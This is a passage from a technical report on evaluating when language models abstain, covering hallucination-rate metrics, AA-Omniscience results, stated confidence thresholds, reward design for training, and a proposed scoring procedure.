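With 100 questions, an error on the surest answer adds 0.052 to the area, one at rank 50 adds 0.007 and one at rank 100 adds 0.0001. If the answer key is wrong for the question the example system answered most confidently, its area could rise from 0.14 to 0.19. Plotting wrong answers as a share of all questions, instead of as a share of the answers so far, largely fixes this imbalance. An error on the surest answer then adds about twice as much as one in the middle.

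A third problem is that the curve uses only the order of the confidences. A system that states 99% confidence in its best answers and 98% in its worst can rank them perfectly, but users wouldn't know what confidence to use as a cutoff. For the same reason, the curve doesn't measure whether a system that decides for itself when to abstain uses a sensible cutoff.

The full curve also requires an answer to every question. If the evaluator draws it only from the answers a system chose to give, withholding the least confident answers lowers the area under it. The three versions of the example system would then get areas of 0.14, 0.10 and 0.05, so the strictest would look best, as it does with selective accuracy.

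### The "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that are not correct. On its AA-Omniscience test, those responses are wrong answers, abstentions and partial answers.

Every abstention lowers this rate or leaves it unchanged, because withholding a wrong answer shrinks the numerator and withholding a correct one increases the denominator. The middle version of the example system has a rate of 18/38, or 47%. If it also withheld ten correct answers, its rate would fall to 18/48, or 37.5%. A system that answered 40 questions chosen at random would have a rate of about 18%, compared with 100% if it answered everything. One that never answered would have a rate of 0%, which is why very small models can rank near the top on this measure.

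Vague replies can also lower the rate, because partial answers count in the denominator but not the numerator. If a question asks for an exact date, a model that gives only the year may avoid an error without expressing uncertainty.

The rate also depends on how many questions a model answers correctly. Suppose two models each give 12 wrong answers to 100 questions. If one gets 79 right and the other gets 30 right, their rates are 12/21, or 57%, and 12/70, or 17%. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a rate of 100%.

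Artificial Analysis' announcement *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, the setting that lets a model reason longest before answering. The earlier GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%, but the increase doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more wrong answers. If accuracy had risen from 60% to 70%, for example, the share of all questions answered wrongly would have fallen from 20% to about 18%. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy on the test, but the announcement doesn't give the percentage.

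### AA-Omniscience results in late 2026

AA-Omniscience covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its main score, first called the Omniscience Index and now the Net Score, is the net score from the first table multiplied by 100. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers gets 0. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) put Claude 4.1 Opus first, mainly because of its low hallucination rate.

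In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, which removes questions that had become too easy or had already been published, and revises ambiguous ones. It has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, and its scores are not comparable with the older ones. The results below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), except those for Claude Fable 5.2, which come from the later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Values marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, with partial answers treated as abstentions.

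| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 67 | about 91% | about 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 63% | about 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 83% | about 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 50% | about 96% |

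Fable 5.2 has the highest index and the highest hallucination rate of the four. It answers so many questions correctly that relatively few remain, but it gives wrong answers to more than half of those instead of declining. Argon answers only about half of the questions and rarely makes a mistake. Its index is 2 points below that of Opus 5.5, which answers many more questions and gives about eight times as many wrong answers.

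The ranking depends heavily on the index's fixed penalty of one point per error. Kalai and colleagues consider this penalty arguably better than none, but not right for every situation. At a threshold of 0.75, where an error loses 3 points, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon all have net scores between 0.42 and 0.44. At 0.9, where the penalty is 9 points, Argon scores about 0.29, Carbon 0.16 and Fable 5.2 −0.29. A user who needs answers to be 90% reliable, and has no other way to tell which ones are, would do better with Argon, even though it answers the fewest questions correctly.

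Published hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Carbon differ. Artificial Analysis gave 11% in October, while *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported 4.2% in November. Both figures are for version 1.1, so the gap probably comes from the effort setting, which Voss doesn't mention. The 11% is for high effort, and the leaderboard shows 4% for Carbon at medium effort. The high-effort rate can't also have fallen to 4%, because the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard is 8%, for another model. The same model can thus look almost three times as prone to guessing at one effort setting as at another, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the setting.

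### Abstentions in the Intelligence Index

AA-Omniscience also counts for 15% of the Intelligence Index, but not through its net score. Accuracy contributes up to 10 points and the "non-hallucination rate", which is one minus the hallucination rate, up to 5:

$$10 \times \text{accuracy} + 5 \times (1 - \text{hallucination rate})$$

The three versions of the example system would get 6.6, 8.8 and 8.6 points. A system that never answered would get 5, as would one that answered every question and got half right.

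The incentive is strongest for a system that hardly ever abstains. If the version that answers everything withheld one correct answer, it would lose 0.10 points for accuracy. But its hallucination rate would fall from 34/34 to 34/35, adding 0.14 points, so its total would rise. Accuracy matters more for systems that already abstain a lot, and abstaining on every question never raises the total of a system that can answer most questions correctly.

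Differences of this size can change a model's position in the overall ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains on the previous version of the Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations. In the current version, Argon would get about 9.6 of the 15 points for AA-Omniscience and Opus 5.5 about 9.0, although Opus 5.5 has the higher net score.

### The hallucination rate as a diagnostic

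Despite the incentives it creates, the hallucination rate is useful alongside other figures. At equal accuracy, a lower rate always means fewer wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39% on the original test, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore answered about 39% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. Accuracy alone would not show this difference, which favours Grok 4 for any user harmed by errors.

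The rate also identifies models that know little but are fairly good at recognising what they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* puts Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B in this group, and suggests that such models may work well with external tools because they can hand over the questions they can't answer. For that use, a model's behaviour when it doesn't know the answer may matter more than how often it knows.

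Together with coverage, the rate is enough to reconstruct the whole record. If h is the hallucination rate and c is coverage, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c - h}{1 - h}$$

For the middle version of the example system, this gives (0.80 − 0.474)/(1 − 0.474), or 62%. The formula is undefined only for a system that answers everything, because it becomes zero divided by zero.

The rate doesn't measure how many of the withheld answers would have been right. The strictest version of the example system withholds 28 such answers. With forced answers, an evaluator can instead identify the questions a system would get wrong and calculate the share it still answers. For the three versions, that share is 34/34 (100%), 18/34 (53%) and 2/34 (6%).

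Defined this way, the rate would on average equal coverage for a system that withheld answers at random, because the system would answer the same share of the questions it would get wrong as of all questions. The middle version's rate of 53% is well below its coverage of 80%, and the strictest version's rate of 6% is far below its coverage of 40%. Answering less would not by itself produce these gaps, so they reflect skill at choosing which answers to withhold.

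## Experiments that state the penalty for errors in the question

Each measure in the previous section rewards a different cutoff for abstaining, and a model usually has no information about which one applies. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the cutoff in the question. They call a question "open rubric" if it states how errors and abstentions are scored, and "closed rubric" if it doesn't.

### What an open rubric looks like

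For a threshold of 0.75, the researchers added a line after the question telling the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and that an abstention would count as 75% correct. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, which gives the same incentives as an error penalty of 3. They preferred rewarding abstention because it made the best choice easier to see, and a small trial with penalties instead gave similar results. For a threshold of zero, they told the model never to abstain and to guess if unsure.

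Any benchmark can add such a line without new questions. The line also removes much of the conflict between accuracy and caution, because a cautious model can guess when the rules favor guessing. With the rule unstated, GPT-5-mini answers 16.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly and abstains on 63.2%, while o4-mini answers 20.6% correctly and abstains on 2.6%. When the question includes an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini scores higher, with 21.8% against 20.2%. Its accuracy rose 5.8 points when it stopped abstaining on about 62% of the questions. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed about the same, only around 9% of these new answers were correct.

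### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They ran each model alone and with the consistency check from the previous section. Abstaining is pointless at a threshold of 0, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. Each cell shows the result without the check, then with it. The columns for the unstated rule repeat the earlier figures for comparison.

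| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score at t = 0.5, rule unstated | Net score at t = 0.5, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 71% → 73% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 50% → 51% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 49% → 51% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 46% → 47% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

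The check lowered all four models' accuracy when the rule was unstated, but it helped all of them at every threshold when the rule was stated. That result is partly by design, because the version of the check used at a threshold of zero never abstains. Kalai and colleagues would answer that a developer can switch versions only if the question includes the rule that applies.

Stating the rule without the check also raised every model's net score at 0.5, with Grok 4's rising from 0.02 to 0.22. Simply telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy by 9 points, so its ordinary accuracy had understated how many questions it could answer correctly.

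The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. At a threshold of 0.75, where an error loses 3 points, and at 0.9, where it loses 9, all four had negative scores without the check. Fewer than 75% and 90% of the answers they gave were right, respectively, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher.

### Abstaining more without following the threshold

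A model can abstain more under a stated rule for reasons that have little to do with the threshold. Moon lists three requirements for following such a rule: abstaining must be an available reply, the model must compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it. An instruction that offers "I abstain" as a reply helps only with the first.

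Moon tested this on the 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) from the experiment on answer drift. The models answered 500 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows average abstention rates.

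| | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. An evaluator who saw only the 91% figure could easily have concluded that the models were following the 75% threshold.

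With the line, abstention was already so high at a threshold of 0.5 that it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested four other open models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. Other changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. Abstention was 55% with a line that only permitted "I don't know" and gave no threshold, and 9% when a request for a short reply was added to the rule at 0.75.

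Averages can hide inconsistent decisions, so Moon also checked each question separately. If a model estimates that it has an 80% chance of being right, it should answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 and abstain at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. If it abstains at 0.5 and then answers the same question at 0.9, no single estimate is consistent with both decisions. Without the extra line, the share of questions with such a reversal ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across the 12 versions and averaged 13.5%. A reversal can show that a model isn't following the threshold, but a model can also pass the check without following it, for example by always abstaining. The check also assumes that the stated threshold doesn't change the model's estimate.

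A further test removed the third requirement by supplying the probability. Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the chance that it was correct, gave the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. The low scores were not always due to the arithmetic. When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the versions of Tulu 3 scored between 0.30 and 0.51, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 before. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the supplied probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstentions on ordinary questions hardly changed with the threshold.

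### Larger models and larger penalties

The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study responded to the threshold under the same wording, so the flat response may be a weakness of small models. For comparison, Moon ran four of the small models on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they also scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, but none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75.

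Kumaran and colleagues also found that abstention rose with the instructed threshold and fell with the model's own confidence. One extra point of confidence offset about 1.05 points of threshold, close to the one-for-one trade-off that the rule requires. However, the overall abstention rate did not match the rule. As Moon notes, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a blind guess had a 25% chance of being correct.

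*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Its test, RiskEval, covers ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Many are cheaper versions of frontier models, so they fall between Moon's models and those of Kalai and colleagues. The prompt gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "ABSTAIN" and a penalty for an error that ranges from 0.1 to 100, which corresponds to confidence thresholds from 9% to 99%. The questions come from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard questions written by experts).

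The models' abstention rates barely changed over this whole range. On HLE, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%. The threshold at a penalty of 10 is 91%, so by its own estimate it should have declined most questions. Averaged over penalties of 10 and above, its decisions matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

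The prompts may explain some of the gap between this result and the case study. Kalai and colleagues state the threshold, while a model in RiskEval has to work it out from the penalty. The RiskEval prompt also asks for the model's "best answer", which could encourage it to answer. The models and questions also differ, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference matters most. Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026.

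### Rewards for abstaining

Offering points for abstaining seems to work better than threatening a loss for errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) use a single prompt that asks the model to state its confidence, announces payoffs, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they require the model to answer anyway.

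In their main setting, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. The cost-loss formula gives a threshold of (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 70%. They then changed one payoff at a time to an extreme value, using GPT-5 mini on PopQA without the principles.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold implied by the payoffs | Errors withheld | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
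| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | always abstain | 78% | 68% |

The penalty of 100 in the third row should have made the model abstain on almost everything, but it had no visible effect. Raising the reward for abstaining did have an effect, though GPT-5 mini still answered many questions when an answer could earn at most 1 point and abstaining earned 40. The size of the reward, which is the threshold itself in Kalai and colleagues' wording, hardly affected Moon's models. Moon suggests that the two results are consistent if whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns.

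Zong and colleagues score the full prompt by subtracting the share of correct answers withheld from the share of errors withheld. This is Peirce's score from 1884, with an abstention treated as a forecast of an error. They compared the prompt with a cutoff on the model's stated confidence, set to withhold the same number of answers. The prompt scored higher than the cutoff for Llama 3 8B (0.49 against 0.28) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.38 against 0.33), but lower for GPT-5 mini (0.44 against 0.48). The average gain of 28.7% they report therefore comes mostly from Llama, the weakest of the three models.

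Peirce's score doesn't depend on the announced payoffs, so it doesn't show whether the models earned more by answering than by declining to answer. The average payoffs below are calculated from the published coverage and error rates, with coverage in brackets.

| Model | Plain question | Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −0.05 (97%) | 0.45 (29%) | 0.34 (56%) |
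| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.11 (100%) | 0.36 (70%) | 0.37 (71%) |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.34 (96%) | 0.40 (0.2%) | 0.21 (45%) |

Always abstaining would earn 0.40. The full prompt works far better than a plain question, but under the payoffs it states, all three models would have scored higher by declining every question. GPT-5 mini did best with the simple instruction, which happened to make it about as cautious as these payoffs warrant. The same instruction made Llama decline 99.8% of the questions, so again the wording changed how often a model abstained without making it more selective.

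### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model gives a confidence but doesn't compare it with the threshold t, a short program can ask for an answer and a confidence, and show the answer only if the confidence exceeds t. Coverage then can't rise as the threshold rises, because any answer that passes a strict threshold also passes a looser one. But the user benefits only if the confidences are accurate enough.

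Wang and colleagues applied this rule to the stated confidences from RiskEval, without recalibrating them. It improved the average score of all ten models on GPQA Diamond. On HLE, with penalties of 10 and above, they report the net score multiplied by 1 − t, which rose from a range of −0.86 to −0.52 across models to a range of −0.46 to −0.004. Every model improved, but none reached zero, so always abstaining would still have scored higher. The rule did no better because the stated confidences were much too high. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89% and had an expected calibration error of 0.50.

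Moon instead applied a cutoff to the 12 small models' recalibrated judgements of their own forced answers. The table compares this cutoff with the "I abstain" line, using net scores calculated from Moon's published scores.

| Threshold | Coverage: line / cutoff | Selective accuracy: line / cutoff | Net score: line / cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.05 / 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.03 / 0.05 |
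| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.05 / 0.01 |

At 0.5, the external cutoff was clearly better for all 12 versions, mainly because it led to many more answers. At 0.75, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. At 0.9, the cutoff was slightly better, but it led to so few answers that users would hardly notice the difference.

These results depend on recalibrating with questions from the same two sets. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the cutoff to the more obscure PopQA, the model answered 29% of the questions at 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. The cutoff from PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, but it still beat the line at 0.5.

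Judging the answers more accurately helps, but the same problem remains. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* left the open model Qwen3-14B unchanged as the source of answers and trained a separate copy to predict whether each answer was right. It compared this selector with a cutoff on the original model's recalibrated self-assessment. On 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers given from 23.0% to 14.5%. Most of the extra coverage came at 0.85, where the original cutoff accepted only two answers and the selector accepted about 21%, of which 89% were right.

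On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the selector let through 14.7% of answers at 0.65, and only 54% of those were right. The selector had been trained and calibrated only on TriviaQA. The strict grading required an exact match with a listed answer. After human review of a sample, the NQ-Open score rose but remained slightly negative.

### Training on threshold-dependent rewards

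A developer can also put the threshold in the prompt during training and make the reward depend on it, so that the model learns to make the comparison itself. Early attempts mostly failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why.

In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes several replies to the same question. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Replies with a positive result become more likely. If a group contains only two different rewards, and a share ρ of the replies earned the higher one, the results are always

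$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

The sizes of the rewards cancel out. Suppose six of eight replies are right and two are wrong. The rewards are 1 and −1 at a threshold of 0.5, and 1 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9. In both cases, the right replies end up with 0.58 and the wrong ones with −1.73. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some information about the size of the penalty, and such groups were rare in training.

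He and colleagues therefore subtract the average but don't divide. In the example, the wrong replies now get −1.5 at a threshold of 0.5 and −7.5 at 0.9. This creates a new problem, because questions with high thresholds dominate the training and make it unstable. To control that, they multiply every reward by

$$(1-t)^b$$

and raise b from 0 to 1 as training proceeds. The factor is the same for every reply at a given threshold, so it doesn't change when answering pays.

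They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions with thresholds between 0 and 0.9, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, average abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and selective accuracy rose from about 68% to 81%. With the older method, abstention was almost the same at every threshold. On competition mathematics, the model's behavior changed even when the threshold changed by only one percentage point.

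This is the clearest evidence so far that a single model can learn to adjust to a stated threshold, but 81% is still short of the 90% requested. Most of the shortfall comes from factual recall. The model met its targets on the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH-500. On the cleaned-up SimpleQA, where it could correctly answer under 5% of the questions, its selective accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, and it scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. A 30-billion-parameter version had the same problem. An external cutoff also remained competitive when He and colleagues applied one to models trained with Damani and colleagues' combined reward. Its average score was better at 4 billion parameters (0.173 against 0.153) but worse at 30 billion (0.146 against 0.188).

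*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B in addition to the selector, but the trained model barely responded to the stated threshold. The analysis also helps explain this result. In the main variant, a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t, which matches He and colleagues' reward with b fixed at 1. The gap between a right and a wrong answer is then always 1, so a group without abstentions provides no information about the threshold. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 points in a control whose reward ignored the stated threshold. He and colleagues also saw almost no response to the threshold when they kept b at 1. Training in the main variant did make the model more cautious, reducing coverage from 79% to 28% and the error rate among its answers from 43% to 22%.

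Moon instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to imitate correct decisions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9, but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more than at 0.5. A version trained at four thresholds did better, with coverage of 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. Both versions were fragile, and adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised coverage at 0.75 to about 93%. Evaluators should therefore test trained models with reworded prompts as well as new thresholds.

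All of these training results come from open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Frontier models already respond somewhat to a stated threshold, so they might learn more from such training, but these experiments don't test that.

### Users who state no threshold

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure they want its answer to be, so an open rubric may test a skill that seldom matters in practice. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use in this respect, but reply that an unstated rule leaves the right behaviour undefined. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, while overstating how many people a lift can carry may do serious harm. If an evaluator applies the same hidden penalty to both questions, a model that judges the stakes well can score lower than one that answers too often or too rarely. A stated penalty at least rewards the model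 for following the instructions in the question. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students, who guess more in exams than in everyday life because they know which situation they are in.

They also see a place for closed rubrics whose penalties fit each question. Such a test could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, but someone would first have to assign a number to each harm. Until then, the company that builds a product can state a threshold on its users' behalf in the instructions the model receives before every conversation. A pharmacy's assistant and a pub-quiz app could run on the same model with different thresholds, if the model follows them.

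## A scoring procedure that does not reward answering less

An evaluator needs results at both the pharmacy's threshold and the pub quiz's to find out whether one model suits both. The results must also count the questions the model declined to answer. Otherwise, a model could improve its results by answering fewer questions. Several researchers have proposed parts of such a test.

Ravikumar recommends that benchmarks score three outcomes (correct, wrong and abstained), report abstention rates next to accuracy, report results separately for different kinds of question, and publish calibration measures. Ravikumar argues that these changes depend on each other. For example, an abstention rate without a score describes a system's caution but gives developers no reason to improve it. Moon asks evaluators to report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the stated threshold,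 and which questions it answers at matched coverage.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* is the closest working example. It scores all questions at thresholds the models had not seen in training and includes "always abstain" among the competitors. The procedure below adds a forced answer to every question and several rules from weather forecasting. The new parts are this combination, the measure of how well a system decides when to answer, and most of the comparisons with trivial policies.

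1. Before testing, fix the questions, the answer key, the thresholds and the fallback.
2. Ask the system for its best guess and a confidence on every question.
3. In separate conversations, state several thresholds and let the system decide whether to answer.
4. Score all questions at each threshold, giving every abstention the value of the fallback.
5. Publish coverage and the net score U(t) at each threshold, reliability and resolution on the forced answers, and the resolution of the decision to answer.
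6. Compare systems on the same questions with confidence intervals, and also at matched coverage and by difficulty.

### Fixing the questions and the fallback

An evaluator who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can determine which policy wins. In the running example, answering at 80% confidence or above is the best policy for t = 0.5, and answering only at 95% is the best for t = 0.75. Choosing the questions or the main comparisons after seeing the results creates the same problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* used a fixed rule to select its test questions and named its five main comparisons before testing. Moon also obtained an outside timestamp showing that the analysis plan existed before grading began.

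The fallback determines the threshold. Suppose that users search the web after an abstention, that they find the right answer 90% of the time, and that the time spent searching is a loss equal to a tenth of the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the fallback is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the threshold t is also 0.8. The evaluator should use the same fallback for every system, because otherwise a good search tool could make one system's abstentions look better than another's.

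The evaluator also needs a rule for scoring failed replies. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* counts an empty or cut-off reply as an error, while Moon counts unfinished reasoning as an abstention. Both rules are defensible, because an empty reply sends the user to the fallback, as an abstention does, but half an answer can mislead. Publishing the number of failed replies lets readers check how much the rule matters.

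### Collecting answers, confidences and decisions

Forcing a model to answer shows how many of its withheld answers would have been right, but the prompt has to rule out abstention clearly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* asked only for a best short answer, and the model gave no usable answer to 216 of the 2,000 TriviaQA questions and 151 of the 500 NQ-Open questions, so the study's confidence measures cover only 89% of the first set and 70% of the second.

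If the system gives no confidence with a reply, the evaluator can count it as 0% when averaging over thresholds, because that gives the same score as abstaining at every threshold. For reliability and resolution, these filled-in zeros can make the system look better than it is, so the evaluator should report the share of missing confidences next to those figures.

The confidences don't show what the system does when it can abstain. To find out, the evaluator starts a new conversation, states a threshold such as 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, and records whether the system answers. A run without a scoring rule shows what most users will experience, and a run with reworded prompts shows whether the decisions depend on the exact phrasing.

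*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for decisions at a stated threshold t. The answers the system gives should be right more than t of the time, and the answers it withholds should be ones that would have been right less than t of the time. Evaluators can check the second condition by forcing the system to answer the questions it declined.

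A system can meet both conditions and still decide badly. At t = 0.75, the policy of answering at 80% confidence or above meets them, even though 40 of its 80 answers come from a group that is right only 60% of the time.

### Scoring every question

With 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, the score at threshold t is

$$S(t) = \frac{\text{correct} + t \times \text{abstained}}{\text{all}} = t + (1-t)\,U(t)$$

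S(t) is convenient for averaging over thresholds. U(t) is easier to read on a plot because always abstaining scores zero at every threshold. Users would do better without the system at any threshold where its curve falls below zero.

Ravikumar shows why a ranking needs that zero line by rescoring the older SimpleQA results of eight models. The table gives net scores for three of the models in points per 100 questions, with their ranks among the eight in brackets.

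| | Correct | Abstained | Net score, penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Net score, penalty 2 (t = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | −5.4 (1st) | −53.5 (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | −22.6 (6th) | −83.4 (6th) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 75.0% | −13.6 (4th) | −32.9 (1st) |
| Always abstain | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Always abstaining, the bottom row, beats all eight models at both penalties. Without that row, Claude 3 Sonnet would seem the best choice in the last column, though it got fewer than 6% of the questions right. The model with the most accurate answers, o1-preview, was right on 47% of the questions it attempted, so anyone with a threshold above 47% should have used none of the eight.

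### Publishing the parts

Suppose the system in the running example answers whenever its stated confidence is above the stated threshold. Its record would look like this:

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 66% | 77.5% | 95% |
| Accuracy of the answers withheld | (none) | 20% | 46.7% |
| Net score U(t) | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
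| Resolution of the decision to answer | 0 | 0.053 | 0.056 |

The forced answers have an accuracy of 66%, a reliability term of 0.048 and a resolution term of 0.0774. These figures help to explain why the net score is lowest at t = 0.75. The system separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its stated confidences are too high, so a developer could raise the score just by correcting them. Correcting the confidences would not raise the score of a system with the same net score but perfect reliability and low resolution.

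The parts also add up. With thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of S(t) is (1 + accuracy − Brier score)/2, a result that Wu and colleagues derive on a slightly different scale. Replacing the Brier score with Murphy's three terms, and writing A for the accuracy of the forced answers, gives

$$\text{average } S = \frac{1 + A^2 + \text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{2}$$

For the running example, the score is (1 + 0.4356 + 0.0774 − 0.048)/2 = 0.7325. Answering more questions correctly raises A, distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones raises resolution, and misstating confidence raises the reliability term, which lowers the score. Coverage does not appear in the formula because every question has a forced answer. The formula assumes that the system's decisions follow its stated confidence. If its actual decisions at the stated thresholds score lower than decisions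 that follow its stated confidence would, the system is not using the information its confidence gives about its accuracy.

### The running example against trivial policies

The table gives S(t) for the running example and for several policies that require little or no skill. The policies of answering all questions, a random 40, or only the top group ignore the threshold.

| Policy | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Average over all t |
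|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Answer a random 40% | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.564 |
| Answer everything | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Answer the top group only | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| State 66% for every answer | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.718 |
| Stated confidences | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.7325 |
| Corrected confidences | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.7565 |
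| Answer exactly the 66 it knows | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

Withholding 60 answers at random lowers the average from 0.66 to 0.564. Withholding the 60 least confident answers raises it to 0.68, so abstaining raises the average only if the system chooses well which answers to withhold.

A system that states 66% for every answer does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, yet its average of 0.718 is higher than that of the top-group policy. Users with thresholds below 66% accept all of its answers, and everyone else uses the fallback. This makes it a more demanding baseline than always abstaining. The example system's stated confidences improve on this baseline's average by only 0.015, and corrected confidences would improve on it by 0.039.

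The averages can still mislead a user whose threshold is known. Stated confidences average 0.7325 against 0.68 for the top-group policy, but almost all of that lead comes from users with thresholds below 0.47. Between 0.47 and 0.80, the top-group policy scores higher except at 0.60, where the 80% group's answers are worth the same as the fallback and the two policies tie. They also tie from 0.80 to 0.95. A buyer with a threshold of 0.75 who looked only at the averages would choose a system that scores 0.77 at that threshold over one that scores 0.83. The evaluator should therefore publish the curve along with the average.

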